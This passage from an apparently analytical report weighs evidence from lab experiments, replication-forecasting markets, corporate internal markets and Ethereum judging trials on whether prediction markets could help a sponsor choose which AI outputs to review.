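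In a pari-mutuel market, as at a racetrack, winners share the pool of bets. In the repeated poll, each student stated probabilities five times, seeing the group's average between rounds, and the experimenters paid everyone according to how accurate the final average was. The table shows the average distance between each method's forecast and the correct forecast given everyone's flips, so lower is better.

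| Method | Simple task | Complex task |
|---|---|---|
| Double auction (traders trade with each other) | 0.262 | 0.696 |
| Pari-mutuel | 0.295 | 0.605 |
| Market scoring rule | 0.419 | 0.527 |
| Repeated poll | 0.266 | 0.418 |

The poll clearly beat the double auction on the complex task, which is the main result of the version published in 2010. The poll's lead over the market scoring rule could easily be due to chance, and so could some of the scoring rule's poor performance on the simple task. Each figure comes from 32 rounds played by only four groups.

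The scoring rule's poor results on the simple task look like the small-*b* problem. Under this method the last report is the forecast, and the last student's report was worse than average in 18 of the 32 rounds. In the poll, the last report was worse than average in 28 rounds, but the forecast averaged all the reports and was worse than average in only 8.

The double auction failed on the complex task partly because the students trading could not attend to all eight contracts. They made 46% of their trades in the two busiest contracts and 8% in the two quietest. They even mispriced two combinations whose probabilities they could have worked out from the rules. A sponsor with 10,000 contracts can expect much more neglect and mispricing.

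Healy and colleagues also checked how often each method beat a forecast based only on the rules of the task, without any coin flips. The poll beat that forecast in 41% of rounds on the simple task and 31% on the complex one. The market scoring rule beat it in 36% and 25%, and the double auction never beat it on the complex task. Groups of three people with real evidence and money at stake usually made the starting forecast worse. This result is more worrying than the ranking of the methods for a sponsor whose market opens at a model's estimate.

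### Rowing races

Field evidence on small markets is more favorable. In the summer of 2006, Jed Christiansen ran 38 play-money markets on British and international rowing races, which he describes in *Prediction Markets: Practical Experiments in Small Markets and Behaviours Observed* (2007). Club rowing gets almost no press coverage, so knowledge about it is scattered among the rowers, much as knowledge about a company's AI outputs might be scattered among its staff. The 183 traders received no prizes for trading well. Over 40% of survey respondents had bet on races they were rowing in.

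The markets contained 399 contracts, one for each crew, and about one crew in ten won. This is enough to calculate something close to recall at budget. The 39 crews with the highest closing prices included 20 of the 38 winners, or 53%, while 39 crews chosen at random would have included about four. The top 79 included 30 winners, or 79%. Low prices were accurate too. Crews priced below 5% had an average price of 1.7%, and 1.6% of them won.

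This result slightly overstates how well the markets would work for triage. Every race has one winner, so traders only had to compare a few crews, whereas a batch of AI outputs can contain any number of defects.

Christiansen concluded that a market needs about 16 traders to be well calibrated. With fewer, favorites won more often than their prices implied. The software moved a price by the same small amount for every share, so a few modest bets couldn't move it far enough. In one race with ten crews, five people each placed a single bet, and the favorite rose only from 10% to 18%. But a single large bet could still move a price too far. In another market, with seven traders, the first bet took one crew from 6% to 69%, and the next twelve bets didn't bring it back down.

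The figure of 16 is rough because it comes from only seven to twelve markets in each size band. Underconfidence also matters less for triage, unless it changes the order of the outputs. That can happen when some outputs get twenty traders and others get two, because an output with a real defect that only two traders noticed may rank below one that twenty traders mildly suspected.

A sponsor can't afford 16 traders for every output. Covering 10,000 outputs would take 160,000 bets. Even if a trader's time cost only 17 cents per bet, the total would be about $27,000, which is more than the whole review budget.

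### Will a published finding replicate?

The closest large-scale parallel is scientific replication, which means repeating a study with new data. This is slow and expensive, so researchers replicate only a small share of published findings. If markets could predict which findings would fail to replicate, research funders would know which to check first.

*Predicting replicability* (2021) pools data from four projects that used similar methods to test how well markets predict whether research findings will replicate. Before the replication results were public, researchers in the field answered a survey about how likely each finding was to replicate. They then received tokens and traded contracts that paid one token if the finding replicated, and the organizers later converted the tokens to money. Markets stayed open for 10 to 14 days. Traders could read the original papers and the replication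 plans, and they knew how likely each replication was to detect a real effect. Typically, 45 to 115 people could trade in each market, with stakes of $50 or $100 per person for the whole set of markets.

The first project, by Dreber and colleagues in 2015, covered 41 psychology findings with known outcomes. Market prices were on the right side of 50% for 71% of them, compared with 58% for the survey. A year later, Camerer and colleagues ran markets on 18 economics experiments. Every market price was above 50%, but seven findings failed to replicate, so the markets were 61% accurate, no better than assuming that every finding would replicate. In *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Science Experiments in Nature and Science* (Camerer, Dreber and colleagues, 2018), the markets were correct for 18 of 21 findings.

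Across all four projects, the markets correctly predicted whether a finding would replicate in 73% of 103 cases. Roughly half of the 103 findings replicated. The correlation with the outcome was 0.58 for market prices and 0.56 for the average survey answer. *Estimating credibility of science claims* (Gordon, 2021), a doctoral thesis that includes the pooled analysis, concludes that markets forecast better than surveys. That may be right, but the correlations differ by only 0.02, and the traders had more time to think and could see each other's prices. A sponsor could get most of the benefit by surveying the same people.

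A newer test had similar but weaker results. *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026) covered classic experiments in social psychology and decision making. Sixteen of the 28 (57%) replicated, while the market had predicted 70% and the survey 65%. The correlation with outcomes was 0.43 for the market and 0.26 for the survey, but with so few studies the true correlations could be much higher or close to zero. Chandrashekar and colleagues conclude that running a replication is much more informative than predicting its outcome.

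These markets are often too optimistic. *Replication Markets in the Social and Behavioural Sciences* reports average beliefs about 10 percentage points above the observed replication rates. An error like that wouldn't affect the ranking.

One experiment closely resembled the proposal for AI review because prices determined which studies the researchers would check. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* (Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues, 2024), 162 social scientists traded on whether 41 online experiments would replicate. The traders knew that the team would replicate the 12 studies with the highest prices, the 12 with the lowest, and two chosen at random. Ten of the top 12 replicated, compared with four of the bottom 12. If prices were unrelated to replication, a gap at least that large in that direction would occur about 2% of the time.

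A reviewer looking for failures would have found eight by checking the 12 lowest-priced contracts and two by checking the 12 highest-priced. This is good evidence that reviewers can use prices to choose what to check when checks are limited, even if traders know prices will be used that way. The result can't show how many failures the market missed, because the team left 15 mid-priced studies unchecked and the lottery covered only two studies.

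### Three thousand papers, 37 checks

In 2019 the US defense research agency DARPA started SCORE, a program to estimate the credibility of about 3,000 papers in the social and behavioral sciences. In 2020 the program planned about 100 replications with newly collected data and about 150 with existing data. *Replication Markets* (2020), written by the team that ran the program's markets, says the main difficulty was paying forecasters when so few forecasts would ever be checked against a result. The team therefore combined markets with surveys that paid by peer prediction.

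COVID-19 restrictions delayed the replications, and the main results came out only in 2026. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* (Mody et al., 2026) compares the forecasts with 37 high-powered replications, which cover about 1% of the papers. A sponsor who settles bets by auditing 100 of 10,000 outputs would check about the same share.

AUC measures how well forecasts rank findings. It is the chance that a randomly chosen finding that replicated had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen one that didn't, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The markets' AUC was 0.76. Their accuracy, the share of findings for which the price was on the right side of 50%, was 73%. A second team, repliCATS, asked small groups to discuss each paper and then averaged their judgments. Its AUC was also 0.76, and its accuracy was 68%.

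The test was too small to show that the tied methods are equally accurate. With 37 outcomes split about evenly, an AUC of 0.76 has a standard error of about 0.08, so one method could be noticeably better than the other without the test detecting it. After seven years and 3,000 papers, the program has shown that both methods beat guessing, but not which one to use. A review sponsor would have the same problem if it judged its market on one period's audits.

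A smaller experiment, reported in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues, 2026), used 15 other findings from the same program. Researchers received $25 to trade on each finding, but only one market in five, chosen at random, paid out. In the markets without trading bots, final prices were on the right side of 50% for nine of the 15 findings. Some participants never traded.

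Software did worse than people in SCORE. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* reports that three automated systems failed to separate findings that replicated from those that didn't. The systems come from a program that began in 2019, so they are a poor guide to current AI models. In a public competition that started in 2025, the median entry's AUC rose from 0.53 in the first round to 0.66 in the second, according to *Predicting Replicability Challenge*.

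### From replications to AI outputs

Accuracy figures from these projects don't transfer to AI review, where failures are probably much rarer. About half of scientific findings fail to replicate, so being right about 73% of them is respectable. But if perhaps 5% of AI outputs are defective, a market that rated every output sound would be right 95% of the time without finding any defects.

AUC transfers better, since it doesn't depend on how common failures are. Suppose a market ranked the 10,000 outputs as well as the SCORE markets ranked findings, with an AUC of 0.76. If the scores of defective and sound outputs follow bell curves of equal width, the top 500 would contain about 115 defects, for a recall of 23%. Random selection would find 25, and the hypothetical model in the running example, with an AUC of about 0.81, finds 150. Reviewing is also more discouraging when defects are rare.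 If half of all outputs were defective, about 90% of the top 500 would be defective, compared with only 23% at a 5% defect rate.

The replication markets also used far more time and money per item than a review sponsor could. Traders had at least ten days to trade on a few dozen findings. Chakravorti and colleagues paid each participant $40 on top of the trading money, so an event with 40 people and five findings cost around $500 per finding. That expense makes sense when the alternative is a new study with hundreds of subjects, but a sponsor whose reviews cost $50 could have each output checked ten times for the same money.

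Expertise seems to matter little for predicting replications. In *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, 233 people without a doctorate in psychology judged 27 findings and were right 59% of the time, or 67% when they were told how strong the original evidence was. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (Marcoci, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2025) found no significant difference in accuracy between beginners and experienced forecasters. Gordon also found that the original study's *p*-value, a standard measure of statistical strength, helps predict whether it will replicate. Much of these markets' accuracy may therefore come from how plausible a finding is and a few numbers in the paper, and the seed price should include that information.

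Experts can also share a wrong idea. Forecasters in Gordon, Viganola and colleagues (2020), *Are replication rates the same across academic fields?*, expected some fields to replicate better than others. But no field was consistently more reliable across the program's different checks, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). Traders in a review market could be just as confident and wrong about which AI model or team produces bad work.

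Markets on AI outputs have a large advantage over markets on replications, because a trader may already know the answer. A defect in a code change exists before anyone trades on it, so a trader can run the code to look for it, or may have hit the bug last week. Nobody trading on a replication can know the result, because the data don't exist yet. One well-informed trader can therefore improve the price more than 16 traders who have only opinions, provided that *b* is small enough for her to move the price and large enough for her profit to justify the effort.

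Verdicts also arrive within days instead of years, so a sponsor can quickly learn which traders are good, and traders' deposits aren't tied up for long. Traders may not improve with practice, though, since Healy and colleagues saw no significant improvement over eight rounds.

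## What did companies' internal prediction markets achieve?

Company markets resemble a review market more closely than replication markets do, because the traders work close to what they are betting on and compete for small prizes. In *Corporate Applications of Prediction Markets*, Strumpf (2009) counted over a hundred companies that had run an internal market in the previous decade or so. In the best-documented cases, the markets' forecasts were at least as good as the companies' existing ones, but most companies soon stopped running the markets.

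### Google, Ford and Firm X

The main study is *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2015), which covers Google, Ford and an anonymous basic-materials company called Firm X. A 2013 draft identifies Firm X as Koch Industries and describes all three companies in detail.

| | Google | Ford | Firm X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | April 2005 to September 2007 | May to December 2010 | March 2008 to January 2013 |
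| Who could trade | All employees | Marketing, engineering and design staff | 58 invited employees |
| People who traded | 1,465 | 902 | 57 |
| Contracts | 1,116 | 149 | 4,278 |
| Trades per contract | 63 | 62 | 3 |
| Rewards | $10,000 in raffle prizes per quarter | A few $100 gift certificates | Publicity for the best traders |

Google's employees bet mostly on the company's quarterly goals, such as how many people would use Gmail or whether a project would finish on time. A third of the questions were fun ones meant to attract traders. Ford's employees forecast weekly sales of six vehicle lines and, in separate markets, whether focus groups would like proposed features such as an in-car vacuum cleaner. Firm X asked almost entirely about outside events that affected its business, including elections, unemployment and the price of spandex in China. Google's employees traded with each other,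 while those at Ford and Firm X traded with an LMSR market maker.

Ford provides the best test of prediction markets against experts, because it employs people to forecast sales and plans production around their forecasts. Cowgill and Zitzewitz compared each expert forecast with the market's forecast from just before the experts issued theirs. The market's mean squared error (the average of the squared misses) was 25% lower than the experts'. The *p*-value was 0.104, so if the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten. Marginal Revolution's *Corporate Prediction Markets Work Well* (2015) quotes the same two figures from the published version.

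That comparison rests on 78 forecasts, covering six vehicle lines over 13 weeks. Since a bad week for car sales probably affects all six lines, there were fewer than 78 independent tests. The experts also knew things that the traders didn't. When Cowgill and Zitzewitz fitted the best combination of the two forecasts, the market's forecast got a weight of 0.67 and the experts' got 0.38. Ford would therefore have done better to use both.

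At the other two companies, the markets were more accurate than a weaker benchmark. Google asked a product manager to divide the possible outcomes into ranges that seemed equally likely, and Cowgill and Zitzewitz calculated the forecast those ranges implied. Prices from about the first day of trading had a 27% lower mean squared error than that forecast. In the same kind of comparison at Firm X, the error was 8% or 9% lower, depending on the type of contract. These differences are statistically significant, but someone choosing ranges for a betting game may not try as hard as someone whose job is forecasting.

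Firm X is the most interesting of the three for AI review, because its prices were well calibrated from the start with an average of only three trades per contract. This shows that an LMSR market can work with very little trade when it opens at sensible prices. But Firm X's traders could look up futures prices and published economic forecasts, so its results don't show that three trades are enough to find a hidden defect.

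A careless choice of opening price distorted Ford's markets on car features. Ford opened every contract at 50 cents, and prices were on average 11 cents too high. Focus groups seem never to have favored the features that divided employees, yet the prices of those features stayed near 50 cents. Prices were more accurate for the most popular features, so the markets' ranking of features was probably more useful than their probabilities. Ford said in 2011 that it had dropped a vacuum cleaner and a bicycle carrier because of the trading.

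### Optimism at Google

Traders in Google's markets were too optimistic about the company. The 2013 draft estimates that they paid about 10 cents too much for a contract on the best outcome for Google and about 10 cents too little for one on the worst. The error was largest, at about 24 cents, on whether projects would finish on time. The error on product quality and demand was small enough to be due to chance. The draft also reports optimism about Ford's car features, but betting on a good outcome at Ford always meant buying, so the data can't separate optimism from a preference for buying. The published abstract mentions the bias only at Google.

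Cowgill and Zitzewitz could match Google's trades to job assignments. They defined insiders as people working on the project in question and their friends. Insiders made about 10% of trades and tended to bet on success, but they did not systematically win or lose money. Programmers earned higher returns and tended to bet against the overpriced contracts. New employees were unusually optimistic. The mood of the whole company also affected prices. The day after Google's share price rose by 2%, contracts on good outcomes cost 3 or 4 cents more than usual.

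The bias shrank from about 21 cents to nothing over two and a half years. Experienced traders bet against it, and people who lost money were more likely to stop trading. Google settled its contracts quarterly, so traders had only about ten rounds of results to learn from in that time. Reviewers of AI outputs could provide as many rounds in ten weeks.

Google's bias could have distorted a ranking, because it was concentrated in questions about the staff's own work. In a review market, a developer who has spent a day with an AI model on a code change may be too confident in it, and her bets would then push it below changes whose authors didn't trade. Google's experience suggests that well-informed colleagues can correct this if enough of them look at the same contract. However, their judgments may not be very independent. *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers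 and Zitzewitz, 2008) found that Google employees who sat within a few feet of each other tended to make similar trades.

### Sales, deadlines and ideas

Hewlett-Packard ran an earlier and much smaller market on printer sales, which Kay-Yut Chen and Charles Plott described in 2002. The market forecast sales more accurately than the company's usual process. An internal market at Siemens predicted that a software project would miss its deadline, although the planning tools showed that it could still be on time. According to Wolfers and Zitzewitz, these markets had only about 20 to 60 traders each and used real money. The companies subsidized them by giving traders an initial portfolio or matching their deposits.

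Hewlett-Packard later tried forecasting with only "12 or 13 people", according to Bernardo Huberman, who directed the research (*Betting to Improve the Odds*, Lohr, 2008). His team tested each participant's attitude to risk and adjusted their predictions accordingly. He said the resulting forecasts of memory-chip prices were up to 70% more accurate than the company's models. That figure is a best case, and Hewlett-Packard was selling the method to other companies at the time.

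Intel's sales-forecasting market, studied by Gillen, Plott and Shum, was closer in size to Ford's. Cowgill and Zitzewitz count 46 combinations of product and period at Intel and 78 at Ford. Both numbers are far smaller than a queue of 10,000 AI outputs.

Some companies used betting to rank a long list, which is closer to triage. In 2007 InterContinental Hotels invited its 1,000 technology staff to propose ideas and bet on each other's. Over 200 people took part and submitted 85 ideas. Each had ten green tokens for good ideas and three red ones for bad ideas. Lohr reports that the company started two projects as a result. But it chose the most accurate bettors by comparing their bets with the final consensus, so nobody learned whether the top ideas were better than the rest. After the first two weeks of its feature markets, Ford similarly began paying traders according to the closing price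 instead of the focus groups' reactions. Ford no longer had to wait for the focus groups, but it also rewarded traders for guessing what their colleagues would do.

### Why companies stopped

Robin Hanson objected to the claim that the markets at these companies worked, on the grounds that the companies discontinued them, according to Information Transfer Economics (2015). Google's and Ford's markets had closed by the time the study appeared, according to *Corporate prediction markets work well, given time* (2015). The same article points out that the study's sample probably makes prediction markets look better than they are, since bad markets close early and the study covers only companies that agreed to share their data.

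Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland wrote the fullest review of why companies abandon prediction markets, *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting* (2021), for the lending company Upstart, which was considering a market of its own. They advised against internal markets in most cases, but said they were much surer that companies abandon them than of why they do. They run a forecasting consultancy and list consultancies among the alternatives to a market, so they have an interest in the answer. Most of the evidence comes from people's recollections, and companies that closed a market often had several reasons.

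Low participation is the easiest cause to measure. Only 36% of the people who traded at Google in one quarter traded again in the next, and only 32% of Ford's sales traders were active three weeks later. At Firm X, where a senior manager had picked the participants, 97% were still trading two months later. Firm X paid no prizes, so money can't be the only reason people keep trading. Servan-Schreiber (2026) makes the same point in *Prediction markets can work without money on the line*, drawing on 25 years in the business and citing an experiment he ran in the early 2000s. The departures at Google and Ford hurt accuracy less than one might expect, because unsuccessful traders were more likely to leave.

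Google's second market suggests that high participation isn't enough to get executives' attention. Employees started the market, called Gleangen, in 2020, and over 10,000 people made more than 175,000 predictions in about a year. But the Google employees who spoke to Astral Codex Ten for *Mantic Monday* saw no evidence that executives paid much attention to it. Its most popular use was predicting when staff would have to return to the office.

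Writing questions takes a lot of work, because traders need to know exactly what will count as a yes. On Gleangen anyone could propose a question, and a dedicated team of moderators checked each one and rewrote it when necessary. Yagudin and colleagues give the example of "Who will control the US Senate?", which sounds clear but could be hard to settle if there are tied votes, independents or senators who defy their party. Questions that are easy to settle also tend to be less useful to managers than questions about the company's real dilemmas, which are hard to define precisely.

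Answering questions costs even more. If 20 employees who earn $50 to $500 an hour each spend one to four hours on a question, it takes $1,000 to $40,000 of their time. For Google, Yagudin and colleagues guess that the total was between $50,000 and $15 million, with $1.5 million as their central figure. That central figure is about $21 for each of the 70,706 trades in Google's first market. The raffle prizes came to about $100,000 over the same period, or $1.41 per trade, so the subsidy was probably a small part of the market's cost.

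Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four companies where senior management had a market closed or restricted after it forecast trouble with a project. One of these projects, which they could not name, became a well-known debacle. They suggest that an executive whose project is failing may prefer that nobody can measure this in advance, or may already know about the problem and not want the whole staff to know. They also suggest that a company may think optimistic employees work harder. Strumpf expects more resistance from middle managers, whose job includes deciding what information reaches the top.

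The law gave executives a better reason for caution. An employee who can see a reliable market forecast about a secret acquisition has inside information and could break the law by trading the company's shares. In an interview quoted by Astral Codex Ten, Google's chief economist, Hal Varian, said this ruled out the questions Google most wanted answered. For example, the company ran no markets on its advertising revenue.

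On this evidence, I think the most important cause was that few forecasts changed a decision, which also explains why the other causes were enough to end the markets.

 

A market could affect a decision only if a busy executive acted on its prices, and usually nothing required her to look at them. Some executives did act on them. At Best Buy in 2006, the price of a contract that the first Shanghai store would open on time fell from $80 to between $40 and $50 (presumably out of $100). The store opened a month late, and a vice president told Lohr that the warning had helped prevent a longer delay. At Google, a senior executive told a company meeting that traders had bet heavily against a hiring goal the company had missed for six quarters. Management changed its plans for the job and filled it the next quarter.

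In other cases, better forecasts made little difference. Yagudin and colleagues note that predicting sales does not increase them, and that a team may take the same steps to catch up whether its chance of meeting a deadline is 30% or 50%. Markets that weren't tied to a decision depended on enthusiasts. Hewlett-Packard's original market seems to have ended when its academic collaboration did, and Google's first market faded after its founders left. Dan Schwarz, who created Google's second market, also describes how hard it was to turn forecasts into decisions in *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google* (2024).

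### Company markets in 2025 and 2026

Google's second internal market has lasted longer than most. Schwarz still calls it the company's current one in *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* (Asterisk, 2026). He describes past trials at Google, Microsoft and several intelligence agencies as small. He also thinks the field has worried too much about the supply of forecasts and too little about who wants them.

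Public betting sites have grown to billions of dollars in trades each month, but prediction markets inside companies have not obviously revived. Most recent business news about prediction markets concerns the public sites. *Prediction markets are now 'bespoke insurance' for businesses* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes a hospitality group that placed a $60,000 trade on Kalshi to offset the revenue it would lose if the Los Angeles Dodgers missed the World Series. The group was buying insurance, and it didn't need its own employees' knowledge to do so.

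Employers also worry about leaks. *As prediction markets gain popularity, HR can help dodge risky bets* (Parisi, 2026) mentions allegations that employees of KPMG and Google used inside information to profit on public sites. When Semafor asked more than 100 companies, banks and other firms about this in March 2026, few had explicit rules. Meta's employees have been testing a play-money prediction app (*Meta employees are now testing Zuckerberg's prediction-market app*, TechSpot, 2026), but Meta appears to be building a product for the public. If a sponsor proposed an internal market today, more employees would understand the idea than in the past, but more lawyers would be nervous about it.

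### Which problems would a review market share?

A market on AI outputs would avoid much of the work of writing questions. Every contract would be on whether a reviewer will find a particular output defective, so the sponsor could define "defective" once and then create 10,000 contracts automatically. People would still argue about borderline cases, but reviewers already have to settle those.

The review market would also be tied to a decision, because the sponsor's software would send the highest-priced outputs to reviewers without anyone having to convince an executive. But if the market opens at a model's estimates and traders change them little, reviewers will check the same outputs as they would have without the market.

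In a market on AI outputs, managers would have less to fear from any single contract, since a defective code change is less serious than a failed flagship project. But anyone could average the prices by team or AI vendor to rank whose work is worst. People near the bottom would have the same reasons to oppose the market as the managers in Cowgill and Zitzewitz's four cases. Inside information should be a smaller problem, because few outputs affect a company's share price, though a serious security flaw could.

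Getting enough participation would be much harder. Matching even Firm X's three trades per contract would take 30,000 trades for each batch of 10,000 outputs. Google's 1,465 traders, with raffle prizes and fun questions to attract them, would have needed about a year to make that many. At $21 per trade, a single trade on each output would cost over eight times the sponsor's budget. Even at the lowest estimate for Google, about 71 cents per trade, three trades on each output would use most of the budget. Employees could cover a few hundred doubtful outputs or report defects they happened to know about, but AI traders would have to do the rest.

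Review questions are easy to write because they are all alike, but that also makes them well suited to the market's main competitor, a statistical model. Yagudin and colleagues found that companies had more success with software that predicts one narrow quantity, such as staff turnover, because each additional prediction costs almost nothing once the software is built. A statistical model would have had few past cases to learn from for Ford's feature markets or Google's hiring goal, but a review queue produces hundreds of verdicts on the same question every period.

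## What happened when people bet on a judge who rates only a sample?

A company that runs a prediction market on its own sales can settle every contract once it knows the sales figures, but most contracts in a review market would never settle because people would review only a sample of the outputs. The closest trials of this arrangement come from the community around the blockchain platform Ethereum, where several groups have built versions of Buterin's distilled human judgement, some of them with betting.

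All of these trials were small, and none involved checking AI work. Their organizers wrote most of the reports, and the same few people appear repeatedly. Clément Lesaege, a co-founder of the dispute-resolution company Kleros, was the judge in one trial, helped run another, and was the most profitable trader in a third.

| Trial | Items | Judgments | Participants | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kleros Foresight, 2026 | 16 films | 5 films rated | 113 traders | Trading credits of $25 or $50 |
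| Deep Funding trial, 2025 | 45 software projects | 628 published comparisons | 30 contest entries, 10 subsidized traders | Over $10,000 in trades |
| Deep Funding round, 2026 | 98 software projects and about 3,700 dependencies | About 500 partway through | About 50 jurors partway through | $350,000 in grants, $1,500 in trades partway through |
| GG23 challenge, 2025 | Projects seeking grants | All funding results known | 11 contest entries | $10,000 in prizes |

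### Sixteen films

Kleros Foresight, described in *16 Movies, 1 Judge, and a Prediction Market*, is the closest match to a review market. Traders predicted the percentile score that the judge, Lesaege, would give each of 16 films, where 65 means he liked it more than 65% of the films he has rated. He would watch only five: the three with the highest market estimates, one drawn at random, and one of his own choice. A contract betting on a high score paid the score in cents, so a contract bought at 55 cents returned 76 cents if he rated the film 76. Bets on the 11 unwatched films made neither a profit nor a loss.

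Trading lasted about four weeks. The results are in Kleros' *What the First Foresight Experiment Taught Us About Predicting Clément's Movie Taste* (2026).

| Film | Why he watched it | Market estimate | His rating | Market error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 Angry Men | Highest estimate | 71 | 27 | +44 |
| Alien | Second highest | 70 | 23 | +47 |
| Bacurau | Third highest | 67 | 30 | +37 |
| Judge Dredd | Random draw | 54 | 37 | +17 |
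| Demolition Man | His own choice | 61 | 76 | −15 |

The market missed by 32 points on average. Guessing 50 for every film would have missed by only 22.

The market's ranking of the five films was worse, with only two of the ten pairs in the right order. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones, was −0.8. An order unrelated to Lesaege's taste would do this badly about one time in 15, so bad luck could explain the result. But the trial gives no reason to think that the market could rank films for him.

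As Kleros stresses, the market beat two other predictors. Scores from the film-rating site Criticker missed by 38 points on average, and ChatGPT with only public information missed by about 42. But all three ranked the two films Lesaege liked best below the other three. His own ChatGPT account, which had a memory of his preferences and past ratings, missed by 19 points and put eight of the ten pairs in the right order. This suggests that a record of the judge's opinions is more useful than a crowd of traders, though five films are too few to show it.

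Kleros blames the high estimates partly on Lesaege's rating habits. He is more likely to remember and rate films he enjoyed, so an average film gets a low percentile among the films he has rated. The payment rule may also have contributed. A trader who thought Alien deserved a 25 would have had little reason to push it out of the top three, because Lesaege would then probably never watch it and she would earn nothing. The trial can't show whether anyone reasoned this way.

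Only Judge Dredd offers an unbiased check of the market's accuracy. Lesaege watched the other four films because the market rated them highly or because he wanted to see them. Foresight therefore had the equivalent of one random audit in a review market. For the next session, Kleros had Lesaege choose the candidate films himself, which may make his ratings easier to predict but doesn't add random checks.

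### Forty-five software projects

Deep Funding is a method for dividing donations among the open-source software that Ethereum depends on. Jurors compare two repositories (online folders that hold a project's code) and say which is more valuable to Ethereum and by what multiple. The organizers convert these comparisons into weights that add up to 100%, and each repository's weight is its share of the money.

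In late 2025 the organizers tested the method on 45 repositories. They used the same jury data to score a modelling contest and to settle a prediction market. Each market contract paid in proportion to one repository's final weight, so a weight of 4% paid 4 cents.

Sources differ on the number of comparisons. The organizers' update, *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*, reports 700. In *Lessons from Building Verdict*, Allan Niemerg, who later rebuilt the jurors' voting app, reports about 650 from 45 jurors. The published file has 628 rows, 407 of which contestants could use for training and public scoring. The organizers kept more comparisons in reserve, which may account for the rest.

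The jury compared only a sample of the possible pairs of repositories. Its 407 comparisons covered 321 different pairs, or about 30% of those possible. Every contract in this market could still settle, because the comparisons produced a weight for each repository. The trial therefore tested whether traders could predict a jury from partial data, but not whether they would trade on items that might never be judged.

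The contest drew 30 entries, and the winner's predictions decided how the money was split. In the market, the organizers gave ten model builders a subsidy to trade with. Five made a profit and three had a small loss. The organizers also put in about $44,000 of liquidity so that others could trade, and got about $38,000 back. They regard the $6,000 loss as the price of information, which works out to $133 per repository.

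The $6,000 the market maker lost went to traders, so traders as a group probably moved prices toward the jury's weights. But the organizers' update doesn't report how far the closing prices were from those weights, or whether the winning model came closer. Five of the ten traders made a profit, but that doesn't settle either question, because traders can profit by improving on poor opening prices even if the closing prices are still less accurate than a good model.

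A fair comparison would also need to score the market and the contest the same way. Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta write in *Deep Funding* that the organizers used different formulas to process the jury's comparisons for each. The three organizers prefer the market for other reasons. It lets people bet on only the repositories they know about, it doesn't reward someone for entering many models in the hope that one wins, and it needs less manual work.

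The organizers also struggled to choose the right amount of liquidity, as a sponsor would in setting *b*.

David Gasquez, who took part in both the contest and the market, warns in *Deep Funding* that entering the market early can matter more than having a good model, which could put off the best modellers. He also asks why the organizers need a market if they are going to collect enough comparisons to calculate the weights directly. For AI review, the reason would have to be that verdicts are too expensive to collect for most outputs.

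His contest entry suggests another reason for doubt. He had nine language models compare pairs of repositories, collected 612 comparisons, and led the public leaderboard for most of the contest without using any jury data. Adding the jury's comparisons didn't improve his score. But he found that simply fitting weights to the published comparisons would have earned a place in the top three, even though such a model would do badly on new comparisons. The leaderboard was therefore a poor test of who could predict the jury.

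### A divided jury

No market can predict a judge better than the judge's own consistency allows. On the blog kronosapiens, a volunteer on the project analyzed an earlier set of 611 votes. When two jurors compared the same pair of major repositories, they chose the same one 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They agreed 89% of the time on the smaller software packages that these repositories use, which differ more in importance. These figures come from only 60 and 28 pairs, respectively, but Niemerg's analysis also found that jurors disagreed about 40% of the time.

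If all pairs are equally difficult, 63% agreement means that each juror sides with the majority about 75% of the time. A forecaster who always predicted the majority view would look wrong in about a quarter of checks against a single juror. AI review would have the same problem if reviewers often disagreed about what counts as a defect. A sponsor should have two people independently review some of the audited outputs to tell bad forecasts from inconsistent verdicts.

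Jurors had even more trouble with the multiples. The median multiple they gave was 5, but the weights that best fit all their answers implied a median of only 1.8. One juror rated Solidity, the main programming language for Ethereum, 999 times as valuable as Remix, a tool for writing programs in it. After the organizers combined this with the other answers, Solidity's share was about 25% of the total funding. The juror had no way to see that effect in the app.

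In *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding*, Gasquez measured how much each juror affected the weights by leaving out one juror at a time. Removing one juror, who had made only 17 of the 407 comparisons, changed the weights by an average of 34%. Removing the next most influential juror changed them by 5%.

The formula for combining answers can matter as much as the answers. Suppose two jurors say that repository A is twice as valuable as B, and a third says it is 999 times as valuable. The table shows the results of combining these answers with different formulas. All but the first and last use logarithms, so that "twice as valuable" and "half as valuable" are equally far from "equal".

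| Formula | Combined multiple |
|---|---|
| Average of the multiples | 334 |
| Least squares on logarithms | 16 |
| Huber loss on logarithms | 3.3 |
| Median | 2 |

The organizers settled the market using Huber loss, which treats small disagreements like least squares but gives large ones (here, those of more than one unit of natural logarithm) less influence. It can discount an extreme answer only if other answers contradict it, and a single juror had judged 79% of the pairs in Gasquez's data. That may be why the formula still produced strange results. Gasquez reports that the repository for Ethereum improvement proposals received 30% of the weight, which jurors didn't find reasonable.

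Traders' profits also depend on this formula, so a sponsor has to set it before trading opens. A verdict of "defective" or "sound" avoids most of the difficulty. Gasquez found no juror who preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, although the multiples jurors gave were often inconsistent. A sponsor that also wants reviewers to rate severity should expect those ratings to be much noisier than the verdicts.

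More time didn't seem to help the jurors. They took a median of 2.8 minutes per pair of major repositories, and those who took longer gave similar answers. The volunteer concludes that jurors should make more and faster judgments. I doubt this applies to code review, where a reviewer can spend the extra time running the program.

### The $350,000 round

The organizers expanded the method for a 2026 grant round run with Gitcoin, a platform that funds open-source software. The round covers 98 repositories and about 3,700 dependencies, the software packages they use. Its markets estimate each repository's share of $350,000, how much of its value is original, and how to divide the rest among its dependencies. If a repository has a 10% share and is 80% original, it keeps $28,000 and passes $7,000 to its dependencies.

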